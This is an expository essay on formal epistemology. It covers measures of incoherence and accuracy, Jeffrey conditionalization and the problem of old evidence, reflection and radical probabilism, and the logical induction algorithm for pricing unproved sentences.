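| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.45 |

Only some ways of reducing incoherence guarantee a gain in accuracy. As before, (0.55, 0.55) dominates her credences and (0.6, 0.4) doesn't. Moving to (0.9, 0.2) reduces her incoherence as much as moving to (0.55, 0.55) does, on both the squared-distance and betting measures, but nearly triples her Brier score if it stays dry.

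The reverse connection is tighter, since any change that lowers the Brier score in every world also reduces the squared distance to coherence. This is because any guaranteed improvement that remains after the change could have been combined with it from the start to give a larger guaranteed improvement.

Moving to (0.6, 0.4) can still be a reasonable choice, even though it isn't guaranteed to improve her accuracy. Given the reliable 60% forecast from the earlier case, she should expect it to score 0.48, which is better than the 0.505 she is certain to get with (0.55, 0.55). The guaranteed improvement is most useful to someone who can't tell which of her two credences is wrong.

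### Gains along the way

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that reducing incoherence and improving accuracy are compatible but not equivalent aims. In their main positive result, credences move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set, with nearness measured by the gap that belongs to the chosen score. If the score is strictly proper, continuous, additive and convex (so that the penalty curves upwards as a credence moves away from the truth), every step along this line reduces incoherence and improves accuracy in every world.

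Most of the gain comes early. Moving halfway from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the Brier score by 0.015, and moving the rest of the way lowers it by only another 0.005. In general, going halfway gives at least three quarters of the improvement in Brier score that going all the way guarantees.

The sure loss also shrinks along this line, as it does along a straight line to any coherent target. Suppose her credences are within d of some coherent set on every statement. After she has moved halfway to the target, they are within d/2 of the point midway between that set and the target, which is also coherent. So the betting measure gives her no reason to prefer (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), or even to (1, 0). The accuracy guarantee does single out a route, and following it also reduces her betting loss.

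Staffel builds on these results in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes her strategy as starting with something valuable that full coherence best promotes, then looking for a measure of distance from coherence on which getting closer brings more of it. This would explain why an ideal that nobody can reach still matters to ordinary people. Staffel offers the strategy as a way of evaluating credences and does not claim that it tells people how to revise them.

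Advising her to move to the nearest coherent credences would run into the original problem. Their distance from her own is zero only if she is already coherent, so a fast way of finding them would also be a fast way of checking coherence. But she doesn't need to find them. Dragonevskiy proves that her Brier score still improves in every world if she considers only some of the constraints on her credences and moves to the nearest credences that satisfy those. If she notices only that her credences in rain and no rain are both 0.6, and so add up to 1.2, changing both to 0.5 lowers her total score by 0.02, whatever mistakes remain elsewhere. Checking every group of up to three statements, or up to any other fixed number, takes only polynomial time. Groups of three would be enough to expose the mistake about the votes.

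### When the nearest coherent credences are the wrong target

Konek objects that the size of a sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. He can choose an option that pays 3 units of utility on heads and 4 on tails, or a riskier one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Guided by his credence in heads, he takes the riskier option, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he moves to the nearest coherent credences, (0.5, 0.5), he becomes immune to Dutch books but takes the safer option, which is worth only 3.8.

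He would do better to move towards (0.2, 0.8), which fits what he knows about the coin. Moving halfway there takes him to (0.2, 0.5), while moving halfway to (0.5, 0.5) takes him to (0.35, 0.35). Both moves cut his sure loss per unit staked from 0.3 to 0.15. But given the known chance, the expected Brier score is 0.41 for (0.2, 0.5) and 0.545 for (0.35, 0.35).

Konek's remedy is to measure practical value with a strictly proper score too, using the average loss over possible decisions that Schervish and Levinstein described. This gives Joshua's case a sensible explanation, but the changes that improve the practical score may differ from those that improve the epistemic score. At (0.9, 0.2), for example, a small step is sure to improve the logarithmic score only if the decrease in the credence in X is less than about 1.13 times the decrease in the credence in not-X. For the spherical score,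 which is also strictly proper, it has to be more than about 1.18 times, so no small step is sure to improve both. Konek therefore has to assume that a person's two scores are sufficiently similar, and doesn't fully defend that assumption.

New evidence can also undo her progress. Babic (2020), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that an incoherent person who updates by Bayes' rule may become more or less coherent depending on the data. Suppose someone has credences of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in not-X, and applies Bayes' rule to each separately. Evidence nine times as likely if X is true changes them to about 0.99 and 0.03, and her sure loss per unit staked falls from 0.05 to less than 0.01. Evidence nine times as likely if X is *false* changes them to about 0.5 and 0.69, and the loss rises to nearly 0.10. She followed the same rule both times, so it seems unfair to call her less rational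 in the second case. This is a good reason not to treat a person's incoherence on one day as a measure of how well she reasons.

The theory of the second best, from economics, raises a more general worry. If someone can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting the others as fully as possible may make matters worse. Daoust (2026), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, argues that the theory's formal model applies to some Bayesian problems, and that talk of "approximating an ideal" is ambiguous. Suppose a hunch Joshua can't shake keeps his credence in heads at 0.9, but he can still choose his credence in tails. Coherence requires 0.1, while the known chance supports 0.8. His expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 1.30 with the coherent choice and 0.81 with the incoherent one, so making his credences coherent would reduce his expected accuracy.

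Daoust raises a further problem in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*. To measure how far someone is from her ideal counterpart, we have to imagine an ideal reasoner with the same evidence. But her evidence may include the fact that she has broken a law of probability, as most participants did in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, and she may sensibly respond by trusting her own calculations less. An ideal reasoner can't have that evidence, because she hasn't broken the law. Daoust allows that the problem doesn't arise for the laws of probability, since they don't depend on anyone's evidence. So the distance to the nearest coherent credences is still well defined, but it leaves out much of what we want to know about how well someone copes with her limitations.

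### Accurate methods with incoherent results

In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad considers which methods a bounded reasoner should use to form her credences, rather than what she should do with the credences she already has. He argues that the more accurate methods are often less coherent.

One of his examples is judging which of two cities is larger. A simple rule called "take the best" goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. It stops at the first clue that favours one city. This rule never produces a circle of judgments, but it lets a single clue outweigh all the others. A natural improvement is to continue until one city is ahead by two clues. Suppose three cities have the following values on five clues, where a higher value suggests a larger city:

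| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The improved rule judges A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. These judgments can't all be true.

Using several methods creates similar risks. Someone who shops for an aunt might think hard once about which cereal she prefers, rely on memory for months, and then think hard again. The new judgment may contradict last week's even though nothing about the cereals has changed. Applying the same quick rule every week would avoid the contradiction, though the rule might give the wrong answer each time. Thorstad suggests that more complex species are likewise more prone to incoherence, and notes that nobody has credibly documented it in plants.

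This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which compares credences with other credences, while Thorstad compares the methods that produce them. When X is true, a careful method that gives her credences of (0.9, 0.2) serves her better than a lazy one that always gives (0.5, 0.5), even though (0.9, 0.2) is dominated. She can use the careful method and then correct the result if that takes little effort. Thorstad doesn't object to giving coherence some weight at that stage, though he doubts that it should have complete priority. His examples make the trade-off plausible but don't establish how common it is, and he leaves a full study of the improved rule's accuracy for other work.

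Dantas (2023), in *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal*, tested two agents in a computer simulation. Each searches a cave for gold and dies if it enters a room with a pit or a monster called the Wumpus. A breeze signals a pit in a neighbouring room and a stench signals the Wumpus, but some breezes and stenches are false alarms. The Bayesian agent has coherent credences about every room and updates them by conditionalization. The other agent believes, disbelieves or withholds judgment, using rules of thumb that allow exceptions, such as "if there is a breeze, the neighbouring rooms have pits". Dantas ran up to 50,000 trials for each setting, awarding 1,000 points for escaping with the gold and deducting 1,000 for dying.

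With pits in 10% of rooms and false alarms in 1%, both agents averaged about 360 points in the largest caves. As false alarms became more common, the Bayesian agent scored higher than the rule-based agent, averaging 94 points to 78 at a false-alarm rate of 30%. When Dantas instead made pits more common, both agents' practical scores fell similarly towards zero.

Whether the rule-based or the Bayesian agent had more accurate beliefs depends on the measure. The rule-based agent can withhold judgment, so simply adding up errors would reward having no beliefs. Dantas instead measured the amounts of truth t and falsehood f in each agent's beliefs, and calculated both (t − f)/(t + f + c), where c is a small constant, and (t − f)/n, where n is the total number of statements at issue. On the first measure, the rule-based agent did better once the probability of a pit exceeded about 0.35, when exploring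 was too dangerous to yield much evidence. On the second, the Bayesian agent always did better.

Dantas prefers the first measure, partly because the Bayesian agent's extra opinions about unexplored rooms didn't help it in practice. But under this measure, an agent with one true belief and no false ones scores about 99% of the maximum, so knowing more hardly improves the score. Dantas attributes the Bayesian agent's lower score to its having an opinion about everything, not to its coherence. The experiment also doesn't compare more and less coherent versions of the same agent, so it provides little evidence about whether partial corrections are worth making.

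The running times are more relevant to a bounded reasoner. As the caves grew, the rule-based agent's computation time increased polynomially and the Bayesian agent's exponentially, yet the two did equally well in practice when there were few false alarms. But the Bayesian agent calculated its credences exactly, and approximating them might have saved much of that time.

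## Changing one's mind without learning a definite fact

In the nineteenth century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In November 1915 Einstein derived this figure from his new theory, and physicists took it as strong evidence for the theory, though nobody had observed anything new about Mercury. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this is a problem for the view that support always comes by conditionalization. If a physicist is already certain of the orbit, her credence in the theory given the orbit is just her credence in the theory, so conditionalizing on the orbit changes nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

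In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and gets the impression that it is green, though it might be blue or even violet. Her credences in green, blue and violet change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Like the reasoner with the smudged printout, she can't name anything she learned for certain that would account for the change.

### A credence in the derivation

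In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed that the physicist does learn something definite in 1915, namely that Einstein's theory entails the orbit. If she already had a credence in this logical statement, she can conditionalize on it.

As Pettigrew explains, her list must include a separate statement that the theory implies the orbit. If she has credences only in the theory and the orbit, a derivation can at most rule out the worlds in which the theory is true and the orbit is different. She already gave those worlds no weight, so nothing changes. With the logical statement added, four kinds of world remain. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.2 to the theory being true and the derivation working, 0.1 to the theory being true and the derivation failing, 0.2 to the theory being false and the derivation working, and 0.5 to the theory being false and the derivation failing. Her credence in the theory is 0.2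 plus 0.1, or 0.3. Finding the derivation raises it to 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5.

With other weights, the derivation would have lowered confidence in the theory. Garber's solution therefore explains how a derivation *can* support a theory, but not why this one should have impressed everybody. It also applies only to a physicist who isn't logically omniscient, since an omniscient one would have been certain from the start whether the derivation works.

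### Bets placed over time

Suppose the physicist will finish her calculation on Friday, and plans to stay at 0.3 even if the derivation works. The philosopher David Lewis devised a set of bets against plans of this kind, which Paul Teller published in 1973. In her case, the bookmaker sells her three tickets today:

| Ticket pays | Price by her credences |
|---|---|
| $1 if the derivation works and the theory is true | 20 cents |
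| 50 cents if the derivation fails | 30 cents |
| 20 cents if the derivation works | 8 cents |

She spends 58 cents. If the derivation fails, she collects 50 cents and loses 8 cents. If it works, she collects 20 cents on the third ticket, and the bookmaker buys the first ticket back at her new price of 30 cents, so she still loses 8 cents. Had she planned to move to 0.5, he would have had to pay 50 cents for the first ticket and could not have made this profit.

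The bookmaker has to know her plan in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports van Fraassen's observation that no such strategy works against someone who has no plan and just happens to end up at 0.3. The bets also depend on the statements she might learn being mutually exclusive. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that if they overlap, even a person who conditionalizes can lose. Whichever of two overlapping statements she learns, her credence that both are true will go up, so a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her beforehand that pays if both are true, then sell it back at a higher price.

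### Scoring a plan for accuracy

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an accuracy argument for conditionalization in 2006. They ask which plan for changing credences has the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with the reasoner's present credences. Suppose the physicist will move to 1/6 if the derivation fails, as conditionalization requires. Her credence in the theory then has an expected Brier score of about 0.183 if she plans to move to 0.5 when the derivation works, and about 0.199 if she plans to stay at 0.3.

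The general proof treats each possible lesson separately. Among the worlds where the derivation works, her present weights make the theory as likely to be true as false, so under a strictly proper score, a credence of 0.5 has a better expected score than any other. The same reasoning applies to the worlds where the derivation fails, so conditionalizing is best overall.

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, object that this argument relies on a controversial principle. Some decision theorists allow people to be averse to risk in ways that conflict with maximizing any expected value. Even if the principle is right, choosing an option with a poor expected value is unwise rather than inconsistent, since the choice sometimes turns out well, as when someone buys a winning lottery ticket.

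Pettigrew and Briggs therefore score the present credences and the planned ones together, by adding their inaccuracies. They prove that if the plan isn't to conditionalize, some other combination of credences and plan has a better total in every world. For example, the physicist has a credence of 0.4 that the derivation works and 0.2 that it works and the theory is true, and plans to stay at 0.3. Compare her with a colleague whose credences in those statements are 0.42 and 0.147, and who plans to move to 0.35, which is 0.147 divided by 0.42. Their total Brier scores are:

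| | Works, theory true | Works, theory false | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physicist | 1.490 | 0.490 | 0.200 |
| Her colleague | 1.487 | 0.481 | 0.198 |

The colleague does better in every case. (The theorem as first published included a false claim about evidence with a credence of 0, but a corrected version supports the same conclusion.)

The colleague and the physicist have different present credences as well as different plans. The dominance argument therefore counts only against the physicist's combination of credences and plan. She could restore consistency without changing her plan by lowering her credence that the derivation works and the theory is true from 0.2 to 0.12. Greaves and Wallace's argument takes her present credences as given, so it implies that she should change the plan. Neither argument by itself shows that she must carry out the plan on Friday.

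Michael Rescorla has pointed out that the standard arguments also assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. This assumption matters more to someone doing long calculations, because a physicist who drops a minus sign may become certain that a derivation works when it doesn't. Pettigrew (2020) gives both a betting argument and a dominance argument that don't need this assumption.

### Learning what one had never considered

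A physicist who had never thought about deriving Mercury's orbit from Einstein's equations had no credence that it could be done, so she can't conditionalize on it. Greaves and Wallace's argument doesn't apply to her, and neither does a similar argument about expected utility that Peter Brown gave in 1976. Both arguments use a weight for each world to calculate an expected value, and her credences don't supply those weights.

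Lewis's bets and the dominance argument still apply, because they compare results world by world. Pettigrew proves that both lead to a norm he calls superconditionalization. It requires that at least one way of weighting the worlds yields an agent's present credences, and also yields each of her planned credences when some worlds are ruled out and the remaining weights are rescaled.

His example again uses the sentences A, B and "A or B". Someone has credences of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4 in them, and is about to find out whether A and B are both true, a question on which she has no credence. If they are, she will become certain of all three sentences. If they aren't, she plans to have credences of 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. One can check the plan by giving a weight of 2/12 to the world where both A and B are true, 1/12 to the world where only A is, 6/12 to the world where only B is, and 3/12 to the world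 where neither is. A is true in worlds with a total weight of 3/12, which matches her present credence of 1/4, and the weights match her other two present credences as well. Ruling out the first world leaves weights of 1, 6 and 3 out of 10, which yield the planned credences, so the plan satisfies the norm.

These are the only weights that fit her present credences, so in effect she conditionalizes using a credence of 1/6 that she never formed. In other cases the norm is much looser. Suppose the physicist has a credence of 0.3 in Einstein's theory, is certain of the orbit, and has no other credences. She may plan to move to 0.5 if she finds a derivation and 1/6 if she finds that there is none, which fits a weight of 0.4 on finding one. She may equally plan to move to 0.9 and 0.1, which fits a weight of 0.25. The norm requires only that 0.3 be some weighted average of the credences she might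 move to.

It does rule out a plan to move to 0.5 in one case and 0.4 in the other. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on the theory from her today for 30 cents and sell it back for at least 40. Raising today's credence to 0.35 and lowering the planned ones to 0.45 and 0.35 would also make her more accurate, as measured by her total Brier score, whether or not the theory is true and whether or not the derivation works.

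A person can have such a plan only if she has foreseen that she might find a derivation. People don't foresee most new ideas even to that extent, so they have no plan that either argument could be used to criticize.

### The cloth by candlelight

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives two conditions that together make conditionalization the right response to new evidence. The reasoner must now fully believe the evidence, and its relevance to every other statement must be the same as before. His own rule for the cloth drops only the condition of full belief. If the glimpse changes her credences in some exclusive and exhaustive possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, her new credence in any statement A should be

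P_new(A) = Σᵢ P_old(A | Eᵢ) · P_new(Eᵢ).

Suppose her credence that the cloth will sell tomorrow is 0.4 given that it is green, 0.4 given that it is blue and 0.8 given that it is violet. Before the glimpse, her overall credence in a sale was 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. If she had become certain of one colour, the rule would have reduced to conditionalization.

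The rule works only if the glimpse did not change how likely she thinks the cloth is to sell given each colour it might be. If the candle also showed a stain, she should be less confident that the cloth will sell, even supposing it is green. Jeffrey left the reasoner to judge whether the condition holds in a given case.

In 1980 Brad Armendt constructed a betting strategy against anyone who adopts a rule that conflicts with Jeffrey's, and Skyrms later proved that followers of Jeffrey's rule are safe from such strategies. Like Lewis's bets, Armendt's work only against people who commit to a different rule in advance.

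The accuracy arguments are less favourable to Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, show that the rule violates their norm that people should minimize the inaccuracy of their beliefs, measured by squared error. To minimize expected inaccuracy by her old credences, she must move to the credences nearest to them that fit her new credences in the colours. If the statements scored are the six combinations of colour and sale, this puts the chance of a sale at 0.465 instead of 0.42. It also makes her certain that the cloth will sell *if* it is violet, where her credence was 0.8 before, although a glimpse of the colour gives her no reason for that change. If the penalty is instead minus the logarithm of her credence in the true combination, the same method gives exactly Jeffrey's rule. It seems more sensible to count this case against squared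 error, or against the method, than against Jeffrey's rule.

Jeffrey's rule has the odd feature that the order of two experiences can affect a person's final credences. Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, illustrates this with two statements, A and B. Someone has a credence of 0.3 that both are true, 0.3 that neither is, and 0.2 in each of the other two combinations. One experience moves her credence in B to 0.6, and a second then moves her credence in A to 0.6. Because she thinks each statement is more likely if the other is true, the second change also raises her credence in B to about 0.615. If the experiences had come in the opposite order, she would have ended with 0.6 for B and about 0.615 for A.

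The order stops mattering if she describes each experience by how strongly it favours one possibility over another, rather than by the credence it leaves her with. If she multiplies the odds on B by 3/2 and the odds on A by 3/2, both statements end up at about 0.619 in either order. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended this method, known as virtual evidence. The glimpse of the cloth favours green, blue and violet in the ratio 56 to 20 to 3. A shop assistant who had thought the three colours equally likely could use this ratio to reach a credence of 0.71 in green, without adopting the first person's views about which colours the shop stocks.

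### What is left when learning need not be certain

Jeffrey did not think his rule was compulsory either. Demski lists five assumptions behind the traditional view: (1) a rational agent has different beliefs over time; (2) her credences at any one time are coherent; (3) only observations give her reasons to change them; (4) she becomes certain of what she observes; and (5) observing something leaves her credences conditional on it unchanged. Radical probabilism keeps the first two and drops the other three, so she can have reason to change her mind without observing anything.

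A person who changes her mind without learning a definite fact must still satisfy one requirement, called reflection, which says that her present credence should equal her present expectation of her future credence. Michael Goldstein proposed it in 1983, and van Fraassen proposed a stronger form in 1984. On van Fraassen's version, her present credence in a statement, on the supposition that her credence in it tomorrow will be r, should be r. Skyrms and Sandy Zabell made reflection central to their accounts of radical probabilism.

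Suppose the physicist's credence in Einstein's theory is 0.3, but she thinks that tomorrow it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, so that on average she expects it to be 0.4. A bookmaker buys from her, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the theory is true. He also sells her, for 40 cents, a certificate that will pay tomorrow's credence in dollars. Tomorrow he pays out on the certificate and sells the ticket back to her for the same amount. Those two payments cancel, so she loses 10 cents whatever her new credence is and whether or not the theory is true. The bookmaker needs to know only her present credence and her average expectation for tomorrow's, not what she will learn.

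Conditionalization automatically satisfies reflection. Van Fraassen's version of reflection also implies conditionalization if an agent knows that each possible lesson would lead her to different credences, because supposing that she will have certain credences is then the same as supposing that she will learn a certain thing. The draft paper *A non-pragmatic dominance argument for conditionalization* uses reflection as a step towards an accuracy argument that doesn't rely on expected accuracy.

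Reflection has well-known counterexamples. In one by William Talbott, a woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. In a year she will have forgotten, and because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, her credence will then be about 0.1. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket today for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti, then buy it back next year for 10 cents. Even so, she would be foolish to lower her credence now. In another, by Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. He can foresee this change exactly, but it should not affect what he believes now.

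Some philosophers reply that these losses differ in kind from the ones that incoherent people face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ray Briggs points out that the bets against someone who violates reflection don't lose in every possible world, because they can win in worlds where her beliefs differ from her actual ones. Briggs concludes that the bets reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. Simon Huttegger accepts that violating reflection is a kind of inconsistency, but holds that inconsistency can be the most reasonable option in bad circumstances. Huttegger's view seems sensible, because the man who took the drug has a problem that will begin in an hour, and his present credence is not the cause.

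In 2013, Huttegger and Kenny Easwaran each derived reflection from expected accuracy, without using bets. Suppose the physicist could choose today what her credence will be tomorrow in each situation that might arise, and wants it to be as accurate as possible, judged by her present credences. Consider all the situations in which her planned credence in the theory is 0.6. Under a strictly proper score, the best single credence for that group is her present credence in the theory conditional on one of those situations arising. If that is 0.5, she expects to be more accurate by replacing 0.6 with 0.5. A plan she can't improve must therefore satisfy van Fraassen's version of reflection, and averaging over the groups gives the weaker version.

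If she expects her credence to drift upwards by d, she expects that subtracting d from tomorrow's credence will improve its Brier score by d². In her case d is 0.1, so the bookmaker takes ten cents, and she expects the subtraction to improve her accuracy by 0.01.

The accuracy argument explains why the drugged man may ignore his future opinion, but the betting argument does not. The accuracy argument covers only future credences that a person would choose for their accuracy, and nobody would choose the drugged man's. The betting argument covers his too, because a bookmaker can profit from any foreseeable drift in credences, whatever causes it.

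### Thinking as a reason to change

Jeffrey had perception in mind. Demski finds it surprising that Jeffrey got so far without considering logical uncertainty, which Demski thinks is the best reason to accept Jeffrey's view. A reasoner who thinks for longer often changes her mind without observing anything, and she can't predict how, because she can't anticipate the result of a computation before running it. For example, a quick test might leave her very confident, but not certain, that some large number is prime. Lewis's bets don't work against her, because the bookmaker would have to predict her response. Likewise, the physicist who had never imagined a derivation can move from 0.3 to 0.5 on reading one, provided she had not expected to become more confident.

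Much of the post is an imaginary debate between Jeffrey and a defender of the traditional view, and readers continued it in the comments. One reader argued that a machine can always be certain that its inference program received a particular message. It could conditionalize on that and allow for faulty sensors in the usual way. Demski replied that the machine would then need a model of everything that might corrupt the message. He added that the usual guarantees of good learning require one of the machine's hypotheses to be true, which can't be expected of a reasoner smaller than the world. But the reader also pointed out that the updating machinery has to begin somewhere, and Demski conceded that Jeffrey never showed how to do without such a boundary. The reader's objection seems right about cameras but less convincing about thought, where the machine would need credences about the outputs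 of its own unfinished computations.

A related objection is that radical probabilism changes very little, because virtual evidence can represent any change that doesn't raise a credence from zero. The same reader gave the example of a neighbour who telephones to say that a burglar alarm is ringing. One can treat the call as virtual evidence about the alarm or conditionalize on the call itself, and the answer is the same. Demski accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. Someone who receives the call has views about how likely it would be if there were a burglar, and works out her new credence from them. When she changes her mind by thinking, the new credence comes first and she can only calculate afterwards what evidence would have justified it, so the calculation doesn't help her decide what to believe.

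The hardest question is which future selves to trust. Demski writes that a radical probabilist trusts the continuation of her own thinking but not the beliefs that a psychedelic pill would give her. When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski admitted that it doesn't, but called it the sensible interpretation of them. Another reader asked what separates corrupting influences from the books and conversations that improve people's thinking. The post offers no general test, and says that people lack a clear specification of what counts as continuing their own reasoning well. The accuracy argument for reflection has the same gap, since it implies that a reasoner should trust the credences she would choose for their accuracy but provides no way to recognize them.

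Reflection also allows beliefs that never settle. Zabell's work connects reflection with convergence. Credences that satisfy reflection form a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. But that probability is the reasoner's own, so she can be sure that her credences will converge and be wrong. In Demski's example, someone is sure that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and thinks the two equally likely. In fact the coin is fair. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss will move her credence in each bias from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3. Her credences therefore never settle, even though she conditionalizes perfectly and expects no drift.

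A bookmaker could repeatedly buy tickets from the reasoner at 1/3 and sell them back to her at 2/3. But if the coin did have one of the biases she considers, he might be left holding a losing ticket, so he lacks the guaranteed profit that Dutch book arguments normally require. When a reader asked which bookmakers count, Demski answered that requiring a guaranteed profit no longer makes sense under logical uncertainty, because future events and beliefs may be computable from what the reasoner already has. Demski would instead count any bookmaker whose strategy runs in polynomial time, and consider the reasoner flawed if such a bookmaker can make unlimited money from her.

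## Pricing unproved sentences in a market: logical induction

Demski's rule about which bookmakers count is close to a criterion that Garrabrant and colleagues stated in 2016, along with an algorithm that meets it. The algorithm puts a price on every sentence of arithmetic, whether or not anyone has proved it, and revises the prices daily. If distant digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, it eventually charges about ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if such a digit is a 7.

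### Theorems, prices and traders

The algorithm works alongside a deductive process, a slow source of theorems. By day n this process has listed finitely many proved sentences, and it never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Such a process will eventually settle whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, but the algorithm is meant to give a sensible credence before then.

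Her credences each day serve as prices, at which anyone may buy dollar tickets from her or sell them to her.

The traders who deal with her are programs. On day n, a trader writes an order, a formula that gives the number of tickets to buy or sell on each sentence, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning the time it takes to write the order grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The order must also be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. For example, a trader may buy ten tickets at 20 cents and gradually fewer as the price approaches 30, but it may not buy ten at every price below 30 cents and suddenly sell ten at 30.

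Most tickets will remain unsettled for a long time, so the definition needs a way to value them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every world that the deductive process has not yet refuted. These are the assignments of true and false that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make every theorem on the day's list true. In each such world, they add the trader's cash to the payout from the trader's tickets. A trader who has just bought one ticket on a remote digit for ten cents is therefore down ten cents in some worlds and up 90 cents in others. Once the list of theorems settles the digit, only one of these values remains. Hacking similarly uses worlds that a person has not yet ruled out, but here a separate program rules them out.

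### What counts as exploitation

A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the worlds not yet refuted on each day. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket on it every day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then. After that, each ticket is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader is $50 ahead by day 100 and keeps gaining forever.

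A trader can exploit the prices even if the tickets never pay out. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5. If the deductive process then proves "A or B", the twenty tickets are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if nobody can ever prove A or B separately. A trader who could keep doing this would exploit the prices.

Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them, and a sequence of such prices is a logical inductor.

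This criterion is weaker than requiring that there be no Dutch book. De Finetti's bookmaker may use any set of bets that exists, however hard it is to find, so all he needs is one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits this complaint to Eells and gives it as a reason for weakening the requirement. A trader, by contrast, has to find its bets in polynomial time, and it gets no credit for a theorem until the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which the theorem is false. The criterion also permits finite losses. The reasoner who once paid 60 cents for a ticket on a sentence and 60 cents for one on its negation lost 20 cents to a Dutch book, but she violates the criterion only if some efficient trader can keep winning money from her without limit.

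The logical induction criterion is stricter than the ban on Dutch books in one respect. A Dutch book must make money in every world, but a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded, even if those gains occur in only some of the worlds not yet ruled out.

### Building the prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so a reasoner can't check her prices against each one separately. The algorithm combines them into a single trader and sets prices that this trader can't exploit.

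The algorithm begins by listing the efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and treats the program as placing no order if it hasn't finished by then. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.

Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. Given a budget of b dollars, it scales down the trader's daily order so that the value of the trader's holdings can't fall below −b dollars in any world not yet refuted. A trader that would never have lost that much trades exactly as before. The right budget for each trader isn't known in advance, so the algorithm includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget.

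It then adds the copies together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can never lose more than

Σₖ Σ_b b · 2^(−k−b) = $2.

If an efficient trader could exploit the prices, its copy with a large enough budget could too. The combined trader would get a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited winnings, which would outweigh the $2 that all the others together might lose. So if the combined trader can't exploit the prices, no efficient trader can.

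The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader makes no profit. Consider an adjustment that adds to each price the number of tickets the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys a ticket only if its price is a dollar and sells one only if its price is zero, so neither trade can make money in any world.

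If there is only one sentence to price, and the trader buys at 20 cents and sells at 40, then at some price in between it does neither, and that is the price to set. Orders must be continuous because a trader who bought at every price below 30 cents and sold at every price from 30 cents up would leave no such price.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader's orders for day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than a dollar. The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient trader.

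The algorithm is not specific to pi or any other topic. It learns because a trader that keeps betting on a false pattern uses up its budget and stops affecting the prices, while a trader that has found a true pattern can place larger and larger orders.

### Why remote digits cost about ten cents

Garrabrant and colleagues use as their test the price on day n of "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) already has more digits than anyone could write down. The sentence is quick to write, but computing the digit is infeasible. The nth digit would be too easy a test, because a trader has enough time on day n to compute it, and the prices would come to follow it.

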